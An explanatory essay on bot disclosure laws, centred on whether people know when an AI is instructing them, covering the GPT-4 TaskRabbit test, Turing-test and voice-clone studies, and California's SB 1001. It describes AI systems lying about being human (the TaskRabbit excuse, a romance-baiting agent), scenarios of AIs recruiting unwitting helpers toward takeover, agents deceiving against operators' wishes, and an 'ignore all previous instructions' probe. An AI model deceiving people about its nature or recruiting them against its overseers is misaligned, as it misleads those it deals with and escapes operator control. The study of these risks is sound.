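# Bot disclosure laws and whether people know when an AI is giving them instructions

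## Taking instructions from an AI without knowing it

Bot disclosure laws require an automated system, or whoever runs or builds it, to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Lawmakers usually have customers and voters in mind, but the laws might also matter to someone who does a job or a favour for an AI system, or approves something for it, believing that a human asked. The question is whether the laws would protect that person, including in the hardest case, where the AI system is acting against the wishes of the people who run it.

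### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known example comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with its GPT-4 language model in 2023. OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether it could gain resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model's reasoning text read "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer to the puzzle.

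The excerpt drew more attention than the testers had expected, and they published a fuller transcript. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people did much of the work. They set the overall objective, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges. They also set the specific task, telling the model in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed, pasted the resulting pages back as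 text, and interpreted ambiguous commands generously.

The researcher also overwrote the model's reasoning at one point. A CAPTCHA had blocked the login to the new account, and the model proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen it either. The researcher instead wrote, roughly, that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and let the run continue.

The model dealt with the worker by itself. It wrote the advertisement ($20 for less than an hour), picked someone from the list, answered questions, asked for extra help with the login, and afterwards left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. It also wrote the denial itself. The parts of the prompt that ARC Evals published did not tell it to hide that it was an AI or to invent a disability, although giving it a false human name certainly suggested hiding that it was an AI.

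The denial gained nothing, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model could submit the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the run rather than press the worker further. OpenAI reported in the same document that ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. A current agent might not need to hire anyone to solve a CAPTCHA. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten families of CAPTCHA, the best agent solved most of them unaided, though it still made errors in selecting icons in order and rearranging boards, and most agents were far from reliable.

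In the transcript, the worker asked about robots only after opening the account and solving one login puzzle. If the law had required only a truthful answer to a direct question, the worker would have learned they were dealing with an AI after giving most of the help. A requirement to give notice at first contact would have told them before they started.

### Agents, principals and unwitting helpers

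The system in the test was an early AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as email, payments and web browsers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) holds that a system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world towards long-term goals with little human intervention. The GPT-4 set-up, in which a researcher operated the browser, ranks rather low on that scale.

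An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an estate agent who lets a landlord's property. In the test, the principal was the ARC team, but the worker thought it was a woman called Mary. The worker was mistaken about both what was sending the messages and who the work was for, and the statement "I am a bot" would have corrected only the first mistake.

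The worker was an unwitting helper, a person who carries out an AI system's instructions or requests while believing they come from a human. Criminal law has a similar concept, the innocent agent, who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. Krook cites the case of a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She gave part of it to their child, who died, and the court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

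Not knowing that an AI is giving the instructions is different from not knowing what they are for. The TaskRabbit worker knew what the job was but not who was asking. Someone who takes a job on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, can know that a machine is involved and still not know the purpose of the errand. Krook describes how an agent could break a criminal plan into errands that are legal and look harmless, such as renting storage space or buying tickets to a match. A label saying that the request came from an AI might make such a helper more curious, but it would not reveal the plan.

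A misaligned AI pursues aims that neither its developers nor its operator (whoever runs it) intended. The GPT-4 case is an imperfect example because the testers chose the aim and the model produced only the false excuse on its own.

### Why human helpers matter to arguments about catastrophe

Software has no hands and cannot sign a lease or hold a bank account in its own right, but people can act for it. Several writers who think AI could cause a catastrophe use this point to answer the objection that a program on a server can do little harm.

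Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an extreme case in *AGI Ruin*. In his scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more capable than any human orders proteins from commercial laboratories by email. It then bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix them, as the first step towards building its own machinery. The person performs only this one physical task, after which the AI needs no more human help.

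Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human skills could defeat humanity if there were very many of them and they had somewhere to run that nobody could shut down. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, and the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger because the property would officially belong to people. He says AIs could recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or sincere promises. He explicitly mentions unwitting helpers only once, among the people who might manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI to a crime boss who runs an empire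 from prison, and say it could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking.

All of this is conjecture, and the protein scenario depends on premises that many readers will reject. The step involving helpers is the least far-fetched, though, because human fraudsters already use email and telephone to get strangers to move money and parcels for them.

The harder objection to relying on disclosure laws is that not all of these helpers are deceived about who is asking. A person under blackmail may know quite well that an AI is behind it, and so may someone who has taken the AI's side. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that when OpenAI switched off its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, and nobody had to trick them. A perfect disclosure law would therefore block only one of several ways an AI could get people's help. That one may still be important, because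 a helper who does not know what is going on has nothing to report and needs no persuading beyond ordinary pay for an ordinary job.

### Who is sending the instructions

How much a disclosure rule can do depends heavily on the sender. Suppose a business sets up an AI agent to chase late deliveries, and the agent writes to drivers under an employee's name because the email template uses one. Nobody meant to deceive the drivers or even thought about it. A clear duty to disclose and a modest risk of a fine would probably be enough to get the business to tell them, since adding a line to the template takes almost no effort.

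Dishonest operators, by contrast, rely on deception. Someone who uses an agent to find people to collect the proceeds of a fraud will not label its messages, and is already breaking laws with much heavier penalties. Krook regards liability in this case as straightforward because the user intended the crime and is responsible for it, even if an agent and several hired workers acted as intermediaries. A disclosure duty adds little to the threat of those penalties. It could do more if it gave marketplaces or model developers a reason to look for unlabelled agents.

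The remaining sender is an AI that acts against its operator's wishes. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to found the company and organise its meetings. The user comes back weeks later and is appalled. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent is not a legal person. That leaves the hired workers, whose liability depends on what they knew. Krook also cites a milder incident from February 2026, in which an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

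Disclosure laws are hard to apply when the sender is an AI agent, because the duty falls on a company or a person who may have done everything right. An operator can instruct an agent to identify itself in every message, and the agent can still leave the line out, just as the GPT-4 model answered a plain question with an invented excuse. A fine would then punish someone who wanted the disclosure made. The prospect of liability would be more useful if it pushed companies towards labels that the agent does not control, such as those an email provider or a marketplace attaches.

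### What the helper is giving

The kinds of help people give an AI also vary, and a disclosure rule that works for one kind can miss another. Paid tasks are the easiest for a rule to cover because they usually run through a platform that holds accounts, messages and payment records, and that could display a notice before the worker accepts. Even after seeing the notice, the worker has a financial reason to continue.

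Unpaid favours leave much less of a record. A volunteer on a forum might test code for a stranger, or an acquaintance might make an introduction. These favours involve no contract and often no intermediary company, and a law limited to commercial dealings would not cover them.

People can also give an AI approvals or access, as when an employee releases a payment, resets a password or grants a permission because a colleague seems to have asked. The employee does almost no work but supplies the authority, which can take one click and leaves little time for a notice to sink in. The TaskRabbit job was similar, although it was a paid task, because the model needed a human to pass the CAPTCHA and the worker's contribution was being one.

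### Four conditions for protection

A disclosure rule can protect someone only if it covers the exchange, the disclosure is made, and the person notices and believes it. The person must then act differently, whether by refusing, checking with a colleague, asking who is behind the request or reporting it.

The protection fails if any one of these fails. Each figure in the table is a share of the people who got past the row above, so the shares multiply. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

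| Condition | Illustrative share | People remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the exchange | 0.6 | 60 |
| The disclosure happens | 0.7 | 42 |
| The person notices and believes it | 0.8 | about 34 |
| The person acts differently | 0.3 | about 10 |

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.1008, so the rule protects about 10 percent of people, even though three of the figures are 0.6 or higher.

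Inspections and fines raise the second figure by giving senders a reason to disclose, but they do not extend the rule to exchanges it leaves out or change what people do with the information. If enforcement were perfect, the 0.7 would become 1 and the total would rise to about 14 percent. The product can never exceed its smallest term, here 0.3, so a regulator with these numbers ought to worry about how people respond before hiring more inspectors. Enforcement could also lower the third figure, because people may stop reading the label if every automated message carries the same one.

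Even if a disclosure rule protected 10 percent of helpers on average, it could prevent much less than 10 percent of the harm. Careless businesses are the most likely to comply, but they are generally the least likely to ask for anything harmful. Dishonest operators and misaligned systems are the most likely not to disclose.

The last figure, 0.3, is also the hardest to estimate from a single case. If the model had admitted to being a robot, the TaskRabbit worker might have walked away or might have finished the job at the same price. It is hard to tell which, because the worker asked the question with a laugh and the words "just want to make it clear". The figure should count only people who change course because of the disclosure, since those who would have recognised the machine unaided learn nothing new from it. The worker partly recognised it, suspecting a robot from one odd request,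 but sent the next answer after a single denial.

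## Checking whether people can tell without being told

A disclosure rule is worth having only if people often fail to recognise an AI without being told. The TaskRabbit worker had an unusual clue, because the request was to solve a CAPTCHA, and most requests contain no such clue.

### How researchers measure recognition

The oldest method is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and picks which one they think is the person. A judge who guesses will be right half the time, so if judges pick the machine in about 50 percent of tests, they cannot tell it from a person.

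In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one partner and says whether it is human. If half the partners are machines, a judge who calls everyone human scores 50 percent without identifying any machines, so researchers also look at how often judges call real people human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77 percent of the time and real people 71 percent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 68 percent of all games but only 60 percent of games against bots.

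In single-message classification, a person reads one text or hears one clip, with no conversation, and labels it human or AI. Chance accuracy is again 50 percent if the two are equally common. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by people. Voice researchers use the same task, and they also ask listeners whether two recordings are of the same person.

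In nearly all of these tests, researchers warn participants that they may be dealing with an AI. A judge in a three-party Turing test knows that one of the two partners is a machine and looks for it throughout the conversation, whereas someone reading their email has no reason to look. The scores therefore probably overstate how often people would recognise an AI in ordinary life. However, researchers also usually tell the model to pass as human, which has the opposite effect on the scores. An AI agent chasing a delivery without that instruction might write in a style that more people would recognise.

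### Typed conversation

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most careful three-party test. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing against the machine. The judge had up to five minutes on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds.

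They tested GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, large language models from OpenAI and Meta, with two prompts. Both prompts told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The longer one also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o without the persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

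| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. This can happen because judges rely on their own ideas of how humans and machines behave, and a real person may not match their idea of a human. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

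The persona made a large difference, but it takes only a paragraph to write, so needing one would hardly slow down a dishonest operator. The lower figures, without the persona, are more relevant to careless businesses. Even in those games, judges mistook the machine for the human more than a third of the time, despite knowing that one of the two was a machine.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, Llama in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. The extra time did not let judges identify either modern model.

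These judges were all in the United States and wrote in English, the language in which models have the most training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own prompt for the role. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. A sample this small could miss a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the results give no sign that Finnish made the model easier to detect.

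Machines don't seem to be obvious in group conversation either. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held timed discussions in which everyone judged everyone else, and participants sometimes mistook models for people.

### Voices

An employee may trust a phone call more than an email because they know the caller's voice. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how convincing these copies are in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs and played clips to 604 listeners in two groups.

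The first group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that any of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80 percent of the time. The typical listener said this about only 11 percent of the pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners were not simply saying yes to everything. This is one of the few results from people who had no warning, and their task was close to what an employee does when a call seems to come from a colleague.

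The second group knew that some clips were AI-generated and had heard examples of both kinds. They recognised 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Both rates are better than chance, but this level of accuracy would be of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a call. If 5 of every 100 calls to an employee used a cloned voice, an employee this accurate would suspect about 3 of the 5 clones and about 31 of the 95 real callers. Only about one suspicion in eleven would be right, so most people would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

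The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as human voices. However, the researchers removed breaths and hesitations from both the human speech and the clones, which made the recordings rather artificial.

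Listeners did worst in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of telephone scams. They got 132 of 352 judgements right, or 37.5 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They relied on emotion and manner of speaking, which generated voices can now imitate.

Live conversation has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and reply aloud. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recorded dialogues and made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the systems to be human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, and real speakers to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely paused or said "um".

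So at least until late 2025, an employee had a better chance of recognising an AI in a spoken conversation than in a short voice message. Those conversational systems are now more than a year old, and developers are trying to fix the faults that made them recognisable.

### When nobody gives a warning

Experiments in which people don't know that an AI might be present are rare, because researchers have to deceive the participants. The best-known one took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments there and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some comments claimed personal experience, for example as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives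 Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to estimate the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

According to the researchers' draft paper, users never raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments. Users also gave the accounts more than a hundred "deltas", which the forum uses to mark comments that changed someone's mind. Some users may have had doubts and kept quiet, since nobody asked them what they thought and the forum's rules forbid them to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. Reddit later said that it had detected many of the fake accounts itself.

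The experiment was widely condemned after the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Critics also objected to the profiling and the invented accounts of trauma. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

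A smaller experiment had ethics board approval and followed people for longer. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) study romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection by text and then push them into a fake investment. The researchers recruited volunteers mostly from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to text two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished.

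On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46 percent) did so for the AI and four (18 percent) for the human. The comparison is imperfect because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, and some people may just have wanted the productivity app more. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their jobs, so they were probably less persuasive than professional fraudsters.

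What the volunteers noticed matters more for disclosure than which partner won. Several had doubts during the week, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of them. One asked whether their partner was using AI to write his answers and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it said it had a poor memory, and the volunteer accepted that.

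At the end, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI. When asked which one, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. That is plausible, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues. The volunteers could use those clues only once they knew that one partner was an AI. This is fairly good evidence for disclosure, because it suggests that even a general notice could help people who would otherwise miss the signs.

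### Whether training or a challenge question helps

There is little evidence that people can learn to recognise AI. If they could, disclosure would matter less. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73 percent of fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a group of listeners who had been taught about phishing (fraud by deceptive messages) still misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips.

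Evidence is mixed on whether people familiar with AI are better at recognizing it. Li and colleagues found that the people most familiar with AI judged 78.8 percent of spoken dialogues correctly, compared with 64.2 percent for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. The medium may explain the difference, because the spoken systems had audible faults that a frequent user could learn to recognize, while the typed personas had fewer faults to notice. Neither experiment trained participants to recognize AI, and Jones and Bergen leave practice with feedback to future work.

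People's ability to spot an AI may depend more on what they ask than on what they know. Most judges in the American test made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The Finnish judges relied heavily on style and were wrong more often than right when they did, often because they took colloquial language as a sign of a human. They did better when they tested for known limits of language models, but they made only 24 judgements this way.

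Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could set their partner a task that humans do better than models, such as counting or judging spatial relations. They did not test this. Such tasks are likely to stop working as models improve, as many CAPTCHAs have. Asking "are you an AI?" works only if the model answers truthfully, and an operator can tell it not to.

A challenge also depends on someone thinking to make it. Judges in a Turing test are there to ask questions, but the volunteers in the texting study had a week to test their partners and mostly saw no need to.

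### Instructions from a boss

None of these experiments gave anyone a work instruction from a supposed manager. The closest was a request to install an app, made by a new friend in a conversation that the researchers required. Workplace messages are often two lines long and follow a standard form, so they offer far fewer clues than a fifteen-minute chat. They also arrive on channels where people expect a human. Gausen and colleagues point out that developers are now building AI into telephone and messaging services, which removes the clue people once got from visiting a chatbot's website.

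Employees have some advantages over the judges. They know how their manager writes and what the manager is likely to ask for, and they can check by phone or in person. The undergraduates had a little shared knowledge too, so they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and current slang. They were more accurate than the Prolific workers, but they still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student 69 percent of the time.

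People who suspect that an AI is giving them instructions probably find it harder to check when the instructions appear to come from someone with authority over them. A judge in a Turing test can type nonsense to a stranger without consequences, but an employee who does that to a real manager looks foolish or insubordinate, so employees need a stronger suspicion before they check. An employer could measure this with tests like the phishing drills companies already run. Staff would agree in advance to occasional tests, and the employer would mix AI-written requests with real ones and count how many of each the staff questioned before complying.

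## California's bot law and other rules on when a bot must identify itself

People often fail to recognise an AI on their own, so a law that protects them has to require someone to tell them. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in 2018. Legislators wrote it with online sales and elections in mind, and its wording is an awkward fit for a person who does a job for an AI agent. The law does not apply if the agent hides that it is an AI without its operator's knowledge.

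### How the bill became narrower

State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February 2018. Researchers had found that highly automated accounts produced close to 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the 2016 presidential election, and the New York Times had exposed a company that sold fake followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. Both findings appear in *Bots* (2018), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing that April.

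The bill was much broader at that point. It would have banned anyone from using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in California online about any subject. Websites with at least 50 million monthly visitors from the United States would also have had to let users report suspected bots, and then decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove them.

Hertzberg also agreed to a change under which the law would have presumed that anyone using a bot intended to mislead people unless they disclosed the bot. Prosecutors would not have had to prove intent, which would have mattered a great deal for AI agents.

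The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 10 in May. In June the Assembly limited it to bots that try to sell something or influence a vote, and the final version dropped both the presumption and the duties on websites. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB1001* (2018), the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 32 votes to 7 on 31 August. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019.

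Some critics thought the final version was too weak. It covered only accounts that were almost entirely automated, but Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, pointed out that people run most fraudulent accounts with some help from software, as when one person operates 100 accounts as a full-time job. Consumers Union asked the legislature to wait a year and write a better bill.

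### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected to the earlier version as too broad. In a letter to Hertzberg, EFF (2018) argued that a bot often carries the speech of the person who wrote it, and that a compulsory label forces that person to say something they would rather not say. It gave the example of artists whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a person or a program is behind an account. It also warned that people wrongly accused of being bots might lose their anonymity by having to prove who they were. EFF expected that websites with 72 hours to decide would make mistakes, and that trolls would report their opponents as bots to silence them.

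Lamo and Calo (2019) give the fullest legal analysis in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They consider a label far milder than censorship, because it does not limit what a bot can post and reveals only that the speaker is not a person. But they doubt that a government could justify requiring one in every context. US courts let governments require businesses to state facts about their products, and under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision such a rule need only be reasonably related to preventing deception. Outside commerce, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a significant interest. Lamo and Calo find it hard to imagine an interest that would justify labelling advertising bots, political bots and poetry bots alike, so they advise legislators to regulate one context at a time.

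The final version met that standard, and EFF welcomed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* recommends the law as a possible template for other legislatures and opposes broader labelling laws, even if that leaves some bots unlabelled.

More recent replies to the free-speech objections point to changes in the technology. In 2018 most bots posted text that a person had written or closely controlled, whereas the operator of a language model may not know what it will write. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), a staff analysis of a later bill, cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself. The staff also argue that a labelling rule doesn't restrict what a bot can discuss, and that courts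 routinely uphold disclosure requirements. They concede that someone could tune a bot so closely to their own views that its output would count as their speech. EFF responds that humans program sophisticated chatbots too.

These objections are weakest when an AI offers someone paid work. An offer of $30 for an errand is commercial speech, which gets less protection than political or artistic speech. A hiring platform also usually has the customer's payment details already, so there is less anonymity to lose. Even EFF accepted in 2018 that some bots should carry labels, and suggested that Google's Duplex might be one of them. Duplex phoned restaurants and hairdressers in a human-sounding voice to make bookings, so the receptionists who took them were helping an AI without knowing it.

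A duty to disclose when asking for unpaid help would be harder to defend, because such requests include appeals from political campaigns and anonymous whistleblowers. A law covering all of them would face most of the objections to Hertzberg's first draft. A legislature that wanted to protect helpers could start with paid work. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, also recommends expanding the commercial part of SB 1001, although its reason is to avoid appearing to single out political speech.

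### What the law requires, element by element

The law is in sections 17940 to 17943 of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 17941 contains the duty to disclose, and its wording was unchanged when Public.Law last verified its page *Business and Professions Code section 17941* in September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), someone breaks the law only if every element below is present.

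California's law counts an online account as a **bot** if software runs it and a person produces none, or almost none, of its activity. An agent with its own account easily fits this definition. An agent that sends a few messages a day from an employee's account probably does not, because the employee still does much of what happens there. If the law treated everything an agent does as the result of the person who set it up, it would cover no bots at all.

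The law covers only online communication, which must take place on a public-facing website or application. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* takes this to exclude messages that only chosen recipients can see, such as spam email. That reading may be too narrow, because "public-facing" describes the website or application, not the message. Anyone can sign up for a courier app, for example, even though its chats are private. The public cannot use a company's internal messaging system, so the law probably doesn't protect an employee who approves a payment there at the request of a hidden AI. It probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls either, although an older California rule requires a person to introduce recorded calls from automatic dialling machines live and to say if the recording uses an artificial voice.

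The duty to disclose falls on the person using the bot, wherever they are, as long as the recipient is in California. "Person" includes individuals, companies, associations and government agencies, but not software. A developer who only supplies the underlying model is not obviously using the bot.

To violate the law, the person using the bot must intend the other person to believe that it is not artificial, so carelessness is not enough. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned clients in *Siri* that this requirement makes a violation harder to prove.

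**A purpose of deceiving about content.** The person using the bot must also hide its identity in order to knowingly deceive the other person about "the content of the communication". This narrows the law considerably. A bot that poses as a human while making an honest offer might not violate it, since what the bot says about the offer is true. A prosecutor could argue that the false identity is part of the content, but on that reading this requirement would add almost nothing to the previous one.

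California's law applies only if the deception is meant to get someone to buy or sell goods or services in a commercial transaction, or to affect how someone votes. Calo has pointed out that neither category is clearly defined when a bot writes unpredictable text. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, he asks how anyone would know that a given message proposes a transaction or affects an election.

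A person who uses a bot and discloses it is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but the law does not say when it must appear. Hertzberg's early draft was more specific. It required audio messages to begin with a spoken notice and video notices to stay on screen for at least four seconds. The final version also does not separately require a truthful answer when someone asks whether they are talking to a bot.

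Section 17942 leaves other legal duties in place and exempts service providers of online platforms, such as web hosts. Section 17943 sets the starting date. The chapter has no penalties of its own, so enforcement depends on other consumer laws.

### Whether the law applies only to large websites

Summaries of SB 1001 disagree about which platforms it covers. The final text does not support EFF's reading, published after Brown signed the bill, that the law targets platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors and so spares small businesses and community forums.

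The duty applies to communication "online", which the law defines without a minimum number of visitors. The 10 million visitor minimum is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses in only one other place, the exemption for service providers. The minimum therefore helps determine who is exempt as a service provider and does not limit where a bot's user has to disclose.

An earlier draft probably explains the confusion. Until 24 August 2018, the bill defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform". That day, the California Legislature added the 10 million figure to the definition of a platform and removed the reference to a platform from the definition of a bot. If it had made only the first change, EFF would have been right. In 2025, the Assembly committee's staff mistakenly quoted the old definition as existing law.

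A hidden bot on a courier app with 50,000 users therefore falls under the same rule as one on Facebook.

### An AI agent hires a courier

Suppose a company in Oakland tells an AI agent to handle its deliveries. The agent opens its own account on a courier app under the name Dana and offers a courier in the city $30 to move a parcel. When the courier asks to meet at the door, the agent says it is stuck in a meeting, and it never mentions that it is an AI.

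The account is a bot because the agent does everything on it, and the courier app is public-facing. Whether hiring someone counts as a "purchase or sale of goods or services" is less obvious. The courier sells a delivery and the company buys it, so the agent's message encourages a sale of services in the ordinary sense of the words. The law protects "another person" and doesn't require that person to be the buyer. But the legislature put the law in the same part of the code as its rules on false advertising, and the debate was about customers and voters, so a court might conclude that "sale" means selling to the public. The literal reading seems better for an independent courier, but it would be strained for an employee, who earns wages and does not normally think of work as a sale.

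Liability also depends on what the company intended. If it told the agent to pose as a human because couriers turn down jobs from machines, it intended to mislead the courier about the agent's identity. But if the parcel contains what the agent said it did and the company pays the $30, the company has hidden the AI without obviously deceiving anyone about the content of the offer, and may well not be liable. If the company tells the agent to describe stolen phones as books, it is also deceiving the courier about content, and the law probably applies.

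So the law is most likely to cover the courier when the operator is already committing fraud. It does little for a courier who just wants to know that Dana is a program before deciding whether to take the job.

California's bot law usually does not apply when an agent asks for a favour, because no one is buying or selling anything. A neighbour who carries a parcel for free, for example, has not sold the company a service. The law could apply if the favour itself promotes a sale, such as when an agent deceives a volunteer into recommending a product to friends, because the person who receives the message does not have to be the buyer. It normally would not apply to a request to test code or make an introduction for a stranger.

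The hardest case is an agent that hides its identity without the owner's knowledge. The owner asked only for cheap deliveries, and the agent chose the name Dana and invented the meeting. The company is using a bot, but nobody has broken SB 1001, because no person intended to mislead the courier and the agent is not a person under the law. The same is true if the agent is misaligned and is moving the parcel for its own purposes. The law doesn't protect the courier in either case. If the owner reads the messages and lets the agent carry on, however, a court could infer intent.

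Hertzberg's abandoned presumption would have given an owner a reason to check how the agent introduced itself, because an owner who failed to disclose would initially have been presumed to have intended the deception.

### AB 410 and the attempt to remove the intent requirement

In February 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced Assembly Bill 410 (AB 410), which would have rewritten the law to address generative AI. The bill's sponsor, the National Youth AI Council, considered the intent requirement outdated because people now encountered convincing bots in health care and customer service as well as in sales and politics.

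The last amended text, as archived in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), defines a bot as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human, and whose output comes almost entirely from generative AI. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have to ensure that it did three things:

- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person
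- answered truthfully if the person later asked whether it was a bot or a human
- refrained from trying to mislead the person about its identity

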